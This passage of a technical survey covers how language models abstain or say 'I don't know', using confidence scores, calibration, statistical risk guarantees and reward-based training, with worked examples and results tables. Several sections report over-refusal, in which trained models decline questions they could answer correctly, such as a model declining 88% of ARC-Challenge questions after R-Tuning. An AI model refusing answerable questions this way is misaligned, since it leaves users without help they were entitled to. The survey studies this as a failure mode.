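In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, the model writes ten more answers with some randomness in its choice of words. The software puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other, given the question. If p_c is the share of the samples in group c, the entropy is

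H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

and the confidence score is −H. Suppose the ten samples for the Tartu question are "1876" four times, "In 1876" twice, "1877" three times and "1889" once.

| Meaning | Samples | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1876 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1877 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1889 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Without grouping, "1876" and "In 1876" would count as different answers and the entropy would be 1.28, so the model would look less certain only because it varied its wording.

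The entropy describes the whole set of samples rather than the answer the user would see. In the example, the score is the same whether the candidate answer is 1876 or 1889. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues raise this objection and instead count how many other samples agree with the candidate. With the same ten samples, this match count is 6 for 1876 and 1 for 1889.

All such scores take a lot of computation, because the system must generate extra answers and then compare them. If it compares every pair, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. Checking only the candidate against each of the others takes fewer comparisons.

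### Scores learned from graded answers

The scores described so far need no examples of the model's mistakes. A probe does, because it is a small classifier that learns to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues take the activations h at the last token of the response and fit

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the constant b using answers already graded as right or wrong, and leaves the language model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues remove any training question that also appears in the test, so the probe cannot score well by memorizing it.

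Once trained, a probe adds almost no work per question, but it needs graded answers and access to the activations, and developers must refit it whenever they change the model. Zhang and colleagues refitted the probe after further training for accuracy, and it ranked answers about as well as before. The other scores often became much less reliable for one of their three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

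A learned selector is a larger version of the same idea. The trained adapter of Terven and colleagues, described earlier, uses the P(True) prompt but changes how the model computes the logits of "True" and "False". Training pushes the "True" logit above the "False" logit for correct candidates and below it for wrong ones. Three training runs together took less than two hours on one machine. Each new question needs a separate scoring step, as with P(True).

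Zhang and colleagues compared the scores that need no training by checking how many of the withheld answers were wrong. The figures below are averages over nine combinations of model and dataset, and within each combination every score had the same coverage.

| Score | Extra work per question | What the scorer needs | Withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | Almost none | Token probabilities | 59.5% |
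| P(True) | One short prompt | Token probabilities | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers and comparisons | Text of the samples | 84.6% |
| Probe | One small calculation | Activations and graded answers | Not reported |
| Learned selector | One scoring prompt | A trainable model and graded answers | Not tested |

With mean log-probability, about four in ten of the withheld answers were correct. Zhang and colleagues give no such figure for the probe, but at the same coverages its average selective risk was 31.5%, about the same as the 31.3% for semantic entropy, and it did not need the ten extra answers. The scores may rank differently on other tasks. On mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues found that the least probable token scored 0.76 and semantic entropy 0.75 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to both possible decisions.

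### Turning a score into a probability

The threshold rule compares t with a probability, but an entropy of 0.90 is not a probability and a raw P(True) of 0.98 is not a reliable one. Logistic calibration converts a score z with

p = σ(αz + β).

The slope α stretches or compresses the scores, and β moves them all up or down. Logistic regression fits α and β to a set of graded answers. Terven and colleagues used 500 questions, separate from the training and test questions. In the Tartu example, α is 0.5 and β is −1.

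| Logit difference z | Raw probability σ(z) | Calibrated probability σ(0.5z − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

As long as α is positive, a larger z always gives a larger p. The answers therefore keep their order, and the rule p > t is the same as

z > [ln(t/(1 − t)) − β]/α.

At t = 0.75, the calibrated score in the example requires z above 4.2, whereas the raw score requires only z above 1.1. Calibration moves the cutoff but doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC stays the same.

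On TriviaQA, Terven and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.779 for P(True) both before and after calibration. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), fell from 0.314 to 0.189. Coverage fell from 71.0% to 20.2% and selective risk from 35.7% to 23.0%. On their scale, which gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, the average score rose from −0.075 to +0.024, so the gate went from scoring worse than always abstaining to scoring slightly better.

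After calibration, the gate released only two of 2,000 answers at t = 0.85, because P(True) scores almost never justified giving an answer an 85% chance of being correct. The learned selector, which had an AUROC of 0.852, released 20.9% of the answers at the same threshold, and 11.3% of those were wrong. Across both thresholds, it released an average of 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of all the answers it released were wrong.

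Terven and colleagues tested whether the selector's advantage came simply from having more graded answers. They used its 8,000 training examples to fit a logistic curve to the original P(True) scores, and the results barely changed. Refitting α and β cannot add information to a P(True) score, whereas the selector learned to use the question and the answer differently.

### Two error rates that a guarantee can limit

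A calibration curve describes one sample of questions and does not guarantee an error rate on new ones. If 5 of 100 released calibration answers are wrong, the true error rate may be well above 5%. Several methods therefore choose a cutoff with a proven limit on errors for new questions. They need a calibration set of questions with known answers and assume that new questions come from the same source. They use only the ranking of the answers, so they also work on uncalibrated scores.

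These guarantees limit different quantities. Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions and the gate releases 200 answers, 50 of which are wrong. Wrong answers then occur on 5% of all questions but make up 25% of the answers released. The 25% is the selective risk, which is the error rate for a user who relies on the answers. Multiplying it by the coverage, the 20% of questions answered, gives the 5%.

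The conformal abstention method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limits the smaller figure. For n calibration questions and a target rate r, it chooses the lowest cutoff that satisfies

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ r,

where k is the number of wrong answers that the gate would release on the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration questions and a target of 5%, k can be at most 49, so a cutoff that released 50 wrong answers would just fail.

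The added 1 accounts for the new question. Even if the gate released a wrong answer to it, there would be at most k + 1 released errors among the n + 1 questions. The new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance that the gate releases a wrong answer to it is at most r. The full proof also requires that a stricter cutoff never increases the number of released errors, which is true here because a stricter cutoff can only withhold more answers.

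The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still give a cutoff that is too permissive. By itself, an average limit of 5% means only that the true error rate will reach 50% for at most one calibration set in ten. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also test stricter versions that hold with high probability. These versions still measure errors as a share of all questions, so a gate that answers only 5% of questions meets a 5% target even if every answer is wrong.

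### Limiting selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set a limit on selective risk for image classifiers. Their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, tries a cutoff on graded examples and counts the m accepted cases and the k errors among them. It then finds the error rate b for which

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ,

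where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate is b. When δ is 5%, a true rate above b would produce so few errors less than 5% of the time, so b is a safe upper limit.

With 5 errors in 100 accepted answers and δ = 5%, b is about 10.2%. With 50 errors in 1,000, it is about 6.3%. The observed error rate is 5% in both cases, but b is lower for the larger sample because its observed rate is less likely to be far below the true rate by chance.

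This calculation is valid for a cutoff fixed in advance. If the algorithm tries many cutoffs and keeps the most permissive one that passes, that cutoff is more likely to have passed by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv search by repeatedly halving the range of cutoffs, which takes about 13 attempts for 5,000 examples, and divide δ among the attempts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they set a target error rate of 1% with δ = 0.1%. The gate accepted 78.6% of new images, and the network was wrong on 0.92% of those. Without a gate, the network was wrong on about 6.5% of images.

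Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, apply the same upper limit, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to answers from language models and choose the most permissive cutoff whose limit stays below the target. The bound applies to one cutoff at a time, so a strict guarantee also requires dividing δ, as above, or stopping the search at the first cutoff that fails. They report that in tests on the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA and on TriviaQA, error rates stayed within the targets and the gate kept more correct answers than an earlier method. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar confidence-interval rule with any uncertainty score.

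Confidence limits of this kind leave a margin for bad luck, which reduces coverage. The conformal rule needs a smaller margin, but its proof does not apply to selective risk, because withholding a correct answer can raise that risk. In the ten-answer example, selective risk rose from 16.7% to 20% when the gate became stricter and coverage fell from 60% to 50%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the rule can fail by any amount when a stricter gate can raise risk.

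*LEC* (2025), short for linear expectation constraints, tries to avoid the problem by keeping a total. For a target risk r, each released error adds 1 − r and each released correct answer subtracts r. With a target of 25%, three correct answers offset one error. The expected total is zero or less exactly when selective risk is within the target. The method picks the most permissive cutoff at which the calibration total is −1 or lower.

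*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which this rule exceeds its target. As an invented illustration, suppose the score is useless and 35% of answers are wrong at every score level, while the target is 25%. If the four most confident calibration answers happen to be correct, which has a chance of about 18%, the total reaches −1 and the gate opens. It then releases answers that are wrong 35% of the time. When the gate stays closed, it releases no answers that could lower this rate, so the selective risk is 35%.

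Two repairs measure how much the choice of cutoff depends on luck. Angelopoulos removes one calibration answer at a time and records K, the largest number of places by which the cutoff moves in the ranking. The correction is

2 × max(r, 1 − r) × E[K]/(n + 1),

where E[K] is the average value of K. With 999 calibration answers, a target of 5% and an average K of 10, this is 1.9 percentage points. Wang, Ye and colleagues show that a correction of this kind has to be divided by the coverage before it applies to selective risk. At 20% coverage, 1.9 points become 9.5.

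The paper's own method starts from a strict cutoff that has passed a check on separate data, and loosens it only by a limited amount. The safety margin is the coverage at the starting cutoff times the gap between its error rate and the target. If that cutoff releases 30% of answers with 15% wrong and the target is 25%, the margin is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. With 1,000 calibration questions, the cutoff can then move past at most 36 more calibration answers, beyond the roughly 300 already above it. The limit is tight because the proof assumes that every additional answer is wrong. On three question-answering datasets, the method released usefully more answers than the starting cutoff, but it could certify little when the margin was small.

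Other recent methods have different drawbacks. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) limits the choice to a fixed grid of cutoffs and adds a correction that covers all of them. This correction is usually larger than one based on stability. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) proves only that the error rate approaches the target as the calibration set grows.

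| Method | Error rate it limits | Form of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Selective risk | Fails for at most a share δ of calibration sets |
| Conformal abstention | Wrong answers among all questions | Holds on average over calibration sets |
| COIN | Selective risk | As in the first row, for a cutoff fixed in advance |
| Linear expectation constraints | Selective risk | Fails in a known counterexample |
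| Expansion from a checked cutoff | Selective risk | Holds on average if the starting margin is valid |
| Asymptotic calibration | Selective risk | Approximate for any finite calibration set |

An operator who needs to limit errors in the answers users see is therefore safest with a confidence bound on selective risk, provided the bound accounts for every cutoff tried. The newer methods may release more answers, but their guarantees hold only on average over calibration sets.

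Every guarantee also depends on how the calibration answers are graded. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked automatic grading by hand on 100 answers from Temporal Sequences, a dataset with many long responses. A common measure of word overlap misjudged 45 of them, while a language model comparing each response with the reference misjudged 4. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found that exact matching had marked 40 correct ones as errors. A guarantee based on those grades would limit how often answers fail to match the reference, even though some of those answers are correct.

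### Errors that repeat across samples

Agreement between samples measures consistency, not correctness. If the model has learned the wrong year for the Tartu railway, all ten samples may give that year. The entropy is then 0, which indicates the highest possible confidence. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement cannot detect errors the model makes with complete confidence.

A guarantee doesn't solve this problem. Suppose all ten samples agree on 40% of questions, and 10% of those unanimous answers are wrong. All the unanimous answers have the same score, so even the strictest cutoff that releases any answers has a selective risk of 10%. A gate could meet a 5% target only by answering nothing.

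A probe or a selector might detect some repeated errors because it learns from graded answers rather than from agreement. The selector's higher coverage and lower risk on TriviaQA show that training can add useful information to P(True). But Terven and colleagues did not separate repeated errors from others, so their results don't show that the selector caught the repeated ones.

### Questions unlike the calibration data

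A gate can also fail when questions come from a new domain. Kamath and colleagues (2020), as summarized by Terven and colleagues, found that a model's raw confidence could be unreliable on such questions. A separate calibrator, trained to predict errors, did better when its training included known examples from outside the original domain.

In a newer study, Terven and colleagues trained and calibrated their selector on TriviaQA, then used it unchanged on 500 questions from NQ-Open. The table combines the results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

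| Gate | Dataset | Coverage | Selective risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated P(True) | TriviaQA | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.779 |
| Calibrated P(True) | NQ-Open | 10.7% | 63.6% | 0.648 |
| Learned selector | TriviaQA | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.852 |
| Learned selector | NQ-Open | 9.5% | 43.0% | 0.787 |

At a threshold of 0.65, more than 65% of the released answers should have been correct. On NQ-Open, only 54% of the answers released by the selector and 37% of those released by P(True) were correct. Both gates scored below zero on average, so refusing every question would have been better at these thresholds.

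The selector's ranking degraded less on NQ-Open than its probabilities did. Its AUROC there was slightly higher than P(True)'s on TriviaQA, but its selective risk was almost twice as high. NQ-Open was harder for the model, so an answer with the same score was less likely to be right. Refitting α and β on graded NQ-Open answers could correct the probabilities, but the gate would then probably release even fewer answers.

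Grading errors account for some of the poor result. After Terven and colleagues corrected the grades of the responses they had reviewed, the selector's average score on NQ-Open rose from −0.012 to −0.004, and the uncertainty range included zero. The evidence that the selector does worse than always abstaining is therefore weaker than the evidence about whether its probabilities transfer.

The guarantees have the same weakness, because they assume that calibration questions and new questions come from the same source. The gate's output doesn't show when this stops being true. The error rate may rise while the scores still look normal, so an operator would have to grade a fresh sample of answers to find out.

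### Closed models and long answers

When a provider returns only the text of an answer, an operator can't use mean log-probability or P(True), which need token probabilities, or a probe, which needs activations. The operator can still measure agreement by sending the question several times and comparing the replies. Kalai and colleagues used this kind of gate in their consistency check on four commercial models. Measuring agreement costs more and misses errors that repeat across samples.

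A selector could also score answers from a closed model, because its only inputs are the question and the candidate answer. Terven and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained to express uncertainty scored the answers of a separate generator. However, the selector might lack facts that the closed model learned in training, and it would need graded examples of the closed model's answers to learn that model's typical mistakes.

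Long answers cause a different problem, because a gate gives one score to the whole reply. If a reply contains ten claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A strict gate would withhold mostly accurate text, while a permissive one would release false claims. The scores are also harder to compute, since two long answers rarely say exactly the same things. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had a language model judge whether responses agreed, and on Temporal Sequences this led to fewer abstentions than a gate based on log-probability. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two performed about equally. Their method still treats each response as either right or wrong.

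An alternative is to split a reply into separate claims and remove the unreliable ones. Wang, Duan and colleagues describe two methods from 2024 that do this with statistical guarantees, but object that the filter can also remove many accurate and useful claims. For example, it could remove the dates and places from a biography and leave only the statement that its subject was a scientist, which is true but may not answer the question.

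## Training a model to say "I don't know"

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to give it examples in which the desired reply is "I don't know".

### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given replies to prompts. To use it for abstention, developers first have to find questions that the particular model can't answer. They put each training question to the model, compare its answers with the reference answer, and replace the reference with "I don't know" where the model failed. This method is usually called R-Tuning, after *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024). *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2024) used similar labels. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant from *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), in which the model is given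 several replies to a question and learns to prefer "I don't know".

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a version of R-Tuning to compare with their own method. They sampled 256 responses to each training question and changed its label to "I don't know" only if none was correct. If even one of the responses to the Tartu question gives the right year, the year stays as the label.

This is a very low bar. If a model gets a question right 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 responses is correct. The question is then labeled as one the model should answer, even though the model gets it wrong 99% of the time.

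R-Tuning had uneven results in tests by Wei and colleagues, who averaged them over four sets of factual questions and gave the models no documents to consult. It raised the abstention rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, from 15% to 47%. But 63% of the answers the model gave were wrong, compared with 62% before training, so it was no more reliable when it answered. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of wrong answers fell from 73% to 54%, but the model declined 79% of the questions after training.

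Training a model to say "I don't know" can also make it decline questions it could answer correctly. *KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) applied R-Tuning to the same Llama model using questions from Google searches, then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 82% of these correctly before R-Tuning, but declined to answer 88% of the full set afterwards.

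The labels can also become outdated, because they describe the model as it was before training. Fine-tuning changes what a model can recall, so it may become able to give the Tartu date while the label for that question is still "I don't know". It may also lose a fact that it is being trained to state. Developers could sample the model again and relabel the data, but that takes another 256 responses per question each time.

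Wei and colleagues used the labels in reinforcement learning, giving a full point for "I don't know" on every relabelled question. The average score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to outdated labels, but the extra reward also changed the incentive to abstain, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels' age.

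### Learning from a group of responses

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by grading responses that the model produces during training. Most of the methods below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to a question, and a grader gives each one a reward. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

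Suppose the model responds to the Tartu question four times, once with "I don't know" and three times with a wrong year. If abstentions and errors earn the same reward, all four rewards equal the group average, so all four advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

A three-way reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. If the model abstains in one of four responses to a question and makes an error in the other three, the average reward is −0.75. The abstention then has an advantage of +0.75 and each error has −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on this question.

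The advantages change when some of the responses are correct:

| Four responses | Average reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of an abstention | Advantage of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | −0.75 | – | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 correct, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 correct, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | +0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

Training favors abstention in the second group because most of the model's attempts were wrong, even though one gave the right year. It discourages abstention in the third group, where most attempts were right.

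The same calculation works for any error penalty L. If a group of G responses contains c correct answers and w errors, the average reward is (c − Lw)/G, and an abstention has an advantage of

(Lw − c)/G.

This is positive when c/(c + w) is less than the threshold t = L/(1 + L). The group comparison therefore applies Chow's rule, using the share of correct attempts as an estimate of the model's chance of being right. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, L is 1 and t is 0.5, as Pan and colleagues also show. GRPO often also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes their size but not their sign.

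### TruthRL

In TruthRL, released in September 2025, Wei and colleagues applied these three rewards directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with another language model as the grader. They tested the models on CRAG and on three datasets not used in training: NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require combining several facts. For comparison, they also trained the same models with a binary reward.

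The table averages the four datasets. The abstention rates and selective risks follow from the reported shares of correct and wrong answers.

| Model and setting | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | None | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% | 62% |
| | Binary reward | 36.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% | 63% |
| | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% | 40% |
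| Qwen, no documents | None | 22.7% | 15.9% | 61.4% | 73% |
| | Binary reward | 28.6% | 0.8% | 70.6% | 71% |
| | Three-way reward | 18.6% | 68.5% | 12.9% | 41% |
| Llama, with documents | None | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% | 59% |
| | Binary reward | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% | 48% |
| | Three-way reward | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% | 30% |
| Qwen, with documents | None | 38.6% | 14.9% | 46.5% | 55% |
| | Binary reward | 47.9% | 2.0% | 50.1% | 51% |
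| | Three-way reward | 37.6% | 47.8% | 14.6% | 28% |

The three-way reward cut errors by more than half in every setting. Without documents, Llama trained with this reward abstained about as often as it did with R-Tuning, but its selective risk was 40% instead of 63%, so it was much better at choosing which questions to decline. On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the Llama model with documents abstained 84.5% of the time.

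The three-way reward raised accuracy above the original model's in only one of the four settings, Llama with documents. The binary reward produced more correct answers than the three-way reward in all four settings, including that one, by about 6 to 10 percentage points, so training a model to abstain gave up some of the accuracy that training could have produced.

At a penalty of 1, both models trained with the three-way reward scored above zero on average, which is better than always abstaining. Without documents, however, both scored below zero on MuSiQue because they still answered too many of its questions for the reward they were trained on.

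Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which move t to 0.25 and 0.75. They concluded that 0 works best, because it gave the highest score on CRAG. But that score also counts an abstention as 0, so it favours the model trained with the same value. If the test instead gives half a point for an abstention, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores highest, with 51.6 points per hundred questions against 49.2.

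### Choosing the penalty before training

A developer who wants a different threshold can train with a different error penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li call this method Reinforced Hesitation in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025). They later added experiments on competition mathematics.

They first checked whether prompts alone would be enough. They gave eleven commercial and open models from 2024 and 2025 questions with a stated penalty of up to 100 points for an error. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the models abstained, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. Some abstained more when the penalty was stated on harder science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 responded to stated penalties more readily, but still not enough.

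Mohamadi and colleagues then trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B with penalties from 0 to 10. They used 3,994 training problems and 2,538 test problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Each model attempted every test problem 16 times.

| Training penalty L | Threshold t | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
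| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The first step, a penalty of 1, removed almost half of the errors and reduced correct answers by less than one percentage point, although about a quarter of the improvement came from fewer badly formatted replies, which count as errors. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lost nearly eight correct answers for each error avoided, which is worthwhile if an error loses 10 points but not if it loses 5.

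The model trained with the same penalty as the test did not always score best. The model trained with a penalty of 1 scored highest at test penalties of 1, 2 and 5. At 5, it earned 56.4 points per hundred problems, compared with 55.7 for the model trained with a penalty of 5. The differences are small. Mohamadi and colleagues also used scores on the same test problems to choose which version of each model to report, so the figures may be slightly too high.

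In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues kept the reward for an error at −1 and varied r, the reward for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on about 8,000 examples and tested them on about 100 questions from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

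| Abstention reward r | Threshold t | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8% / 48.6% / 6.6% | 65.4% / 27.3% / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

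Qwen's steadier behaviour, which Jha and colleagues attribute to its size, may have a simpler explanation in its higher accuracy. Qwen's accuracy of 67.5% was above all four thresholds. Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly without the fifth option, which puts it between the thresholds of 0.375 and 0.5. Under the threshold rule, a model with that accuracy that cannot tell which of its answers are right should answer everything at 0.375 and nothing at 0.5. Granite came close to this, though the few answers it gave at 0.5 were right about 70% of the time, so it had some ability to choose which questions to answer.

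According to the study's abstract, moderate rewards reduce errors "without severe accuracy degradation", but the results don't consistently support this. At r = 0, Qwen made about as many errors as before training, and its share of correct answers fell by almost 10 percentage points. At r = 0.3, its error rate and its share of correct answers both fell by 17 points. With about 100 test questions, chance could move any of these figures by several points.

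On open-ended mathematics, the reward failed to teach Granite to abstain. The untrained model said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases, so its groups of responses almost never contained an abstention to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Because the replacements were random, they don't indicate which questions are hard, but they make the model abstain often enough for reinforcement learning to have abstentions to reward.

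After both steps, Granite abstained on 39% of the problems, and 43% of its answers were wrong. The version that never learned to abstain answered every problem and was wrong on 34%. The two runs used different abstention rewards, so the comparison is not controlled, but the training needed to introduce abstention seems to have made Granite's answers less accurate.

### Rewards that depend on the question

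A fixed reward for abstaining treats all questions alike. Three methods from 2026 instead adjust the reward according to how often the model's other responses to the same question are right.

KARL, which Gao and colleagues released in April, checks whether any response in the group is correct. If at least one is, correct answers get a reward of 1, while abstentions and errors both get −1. If none is, abstentions get 1 and errors get −1. This check serves the same purpose as R-Tuning's labels, but it stays current because it uses the model's latest responses.

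The rule also lowers the threshold for answering. Suppose a model gets a question right with probability p. The average reward for answering is 2p − 1. In a group of eight where the other seven responses are all attempts, the reward for abstaining is 1 if all seven are wrong and −1 otherwise, for an average of 2(1 − p)^7 − 1. The two averages are equal when p is about 0.2. KARL therefore encourages answers that the 1, 0, −1 reward would discourage, and its threshold depends on group size rather than on the penalty for an error.

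KARL also trains in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward, which helps the model improve its answers before it learns to decline. The second stage uses the adaptive reward throughout. Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, and the table gives results on other questions from the same dataset.

| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Selective risk |
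|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 59% |
| | Binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 44% |
| | Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 25% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | 66% |
| | Binary reward | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 63% |
| | Fixed three-way reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 30% |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 48% |

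KARL kept more correct answers than the fixed reward, but it also made more errors, and a larger share of its answers were wrong. Which method scores higher depends on the penalty for an error. For Llama, KARL scores higher if the penalty is below about 1.5 points. For Qwen, the fixed reward already scores higher at a penalty of 1 point. Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a different measure, which lowers the score of a model that abstains often and answers few questions correctly. KARL ranks first on that measure for both models.

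The two-stage schedule seems to matter more than the adaptive reward. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama with the adaptive reward alone, it answered 36.0% of the questions correctly and got 14.0% wrong, close to its results with the fixed reward. With only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, for the same reason that Granite did on mathematics.

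TIAR, released in May by Pan and colleagues, makes a smaller change. It calculates p̂, the share of attempts in the group that were correct, and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. This adjustment ranges from +1 when every attempt failed to −1 when every attempt succeeded. It is zero at p̂ = 0.5, where the ordinary advantage of abstaining is also zero, so it strengthens the fixed reward's existing push toward answering or abstaining but leaves the threshold at 0.5.

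The software adds this term after it has calculated the other advantages. Changing the reward would also change the group's average, so a rare correct answer to a hard question would receive less credit. When Pan and colleagues changed the reward instead, average accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection that consists largely of questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Its main measure, abstention F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. With Llama, TIAR beat the fixed reward in abstention F1 on 17 of 31 datasets and in accuracy on 11 of 24. Each result comes from a single training run. An adjustment of 0.3 times the normal size did worse than either no adjustment or one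 of half the normal size, which suggests that chance differences between runs may be as large as the effect. The test also provides little evidence about whether a model can tell which facts it remembers.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, released in January, separate abstentions from answers altogether. They compare correct and wrong answers only with each other. An abstention then receives the advantage of a correct answer multiplied by

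γ = [P_w/(P_a + P_w)] × (1 − P_a) − [P_c/(P_c + P_w)] × P_a,

where P_c, P_w and P_a are the shares of correct, wrong and abstaining responses in the group. The first term raises the reward for abstaining when errors are common, and the second lowers it when the model is usually right but often abstains. Training skips groups without at least one correct and one wrong answer.

Zeng and colleagues object to a fixed reward for abstaining because, once the model does well on a question, abstaining earns less on average than answering. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention r and a wrong answer 0, this happens when the share of attempts that are correct exceeds r, which is what the threshold rule is meant to do. UCPO replaces the rule with a control on how often the model abstains. If two-thirds of the model's attempts at a question are right, γ is +0.21 when a quarter of its responses are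 abstentions, but −0.21 when half are. Abstaining can therefore be a good or a bad choice at the same chance of being right.

Zeng and colleagues tested UCPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. UCPO had the lowest average selective risk in all four comparisons. The table shows Llama's results on MMLU-Redux2, a test of general knowledge. The shares of questions are calculated from the precision and F1 scores in the paper.

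| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| Binary reward | 71% | 0% | 29% | 29% |
| Fixed abstention reward, r = 0.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| UCPO | 60% | 26% | 14% | 19% |

Compared with the fixed reward, UCPO lost about 1.5 correct answers for each error it avoided. This is again a different balance between answering and abstaining, not a clear improvement. On the multiple-choice tests, UCPO's average F1 score, which also penalizes lost correct answers, was slightly below the untrained model's for both Llama and Qwen. Zeng and colleagues reply that the untrained models get some credit for lucky guesses, which is true of any multiple-choice test.

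The evidence for UCPO is stronger on mathematics with Llama, which solved only 19% of the problems before training. With fixed rewards of 0.5 and 0.8, the model declined most of the problems. With UCPO, it abstained on 39% and had a lower selective risk. Adaptive rewards may therefore be most useful for keeping a model from refusing nearly everything. The results for the three methods don't show that any of them makes a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones when the share of questions answered is the same.

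### Better answers, but a fixed threshold

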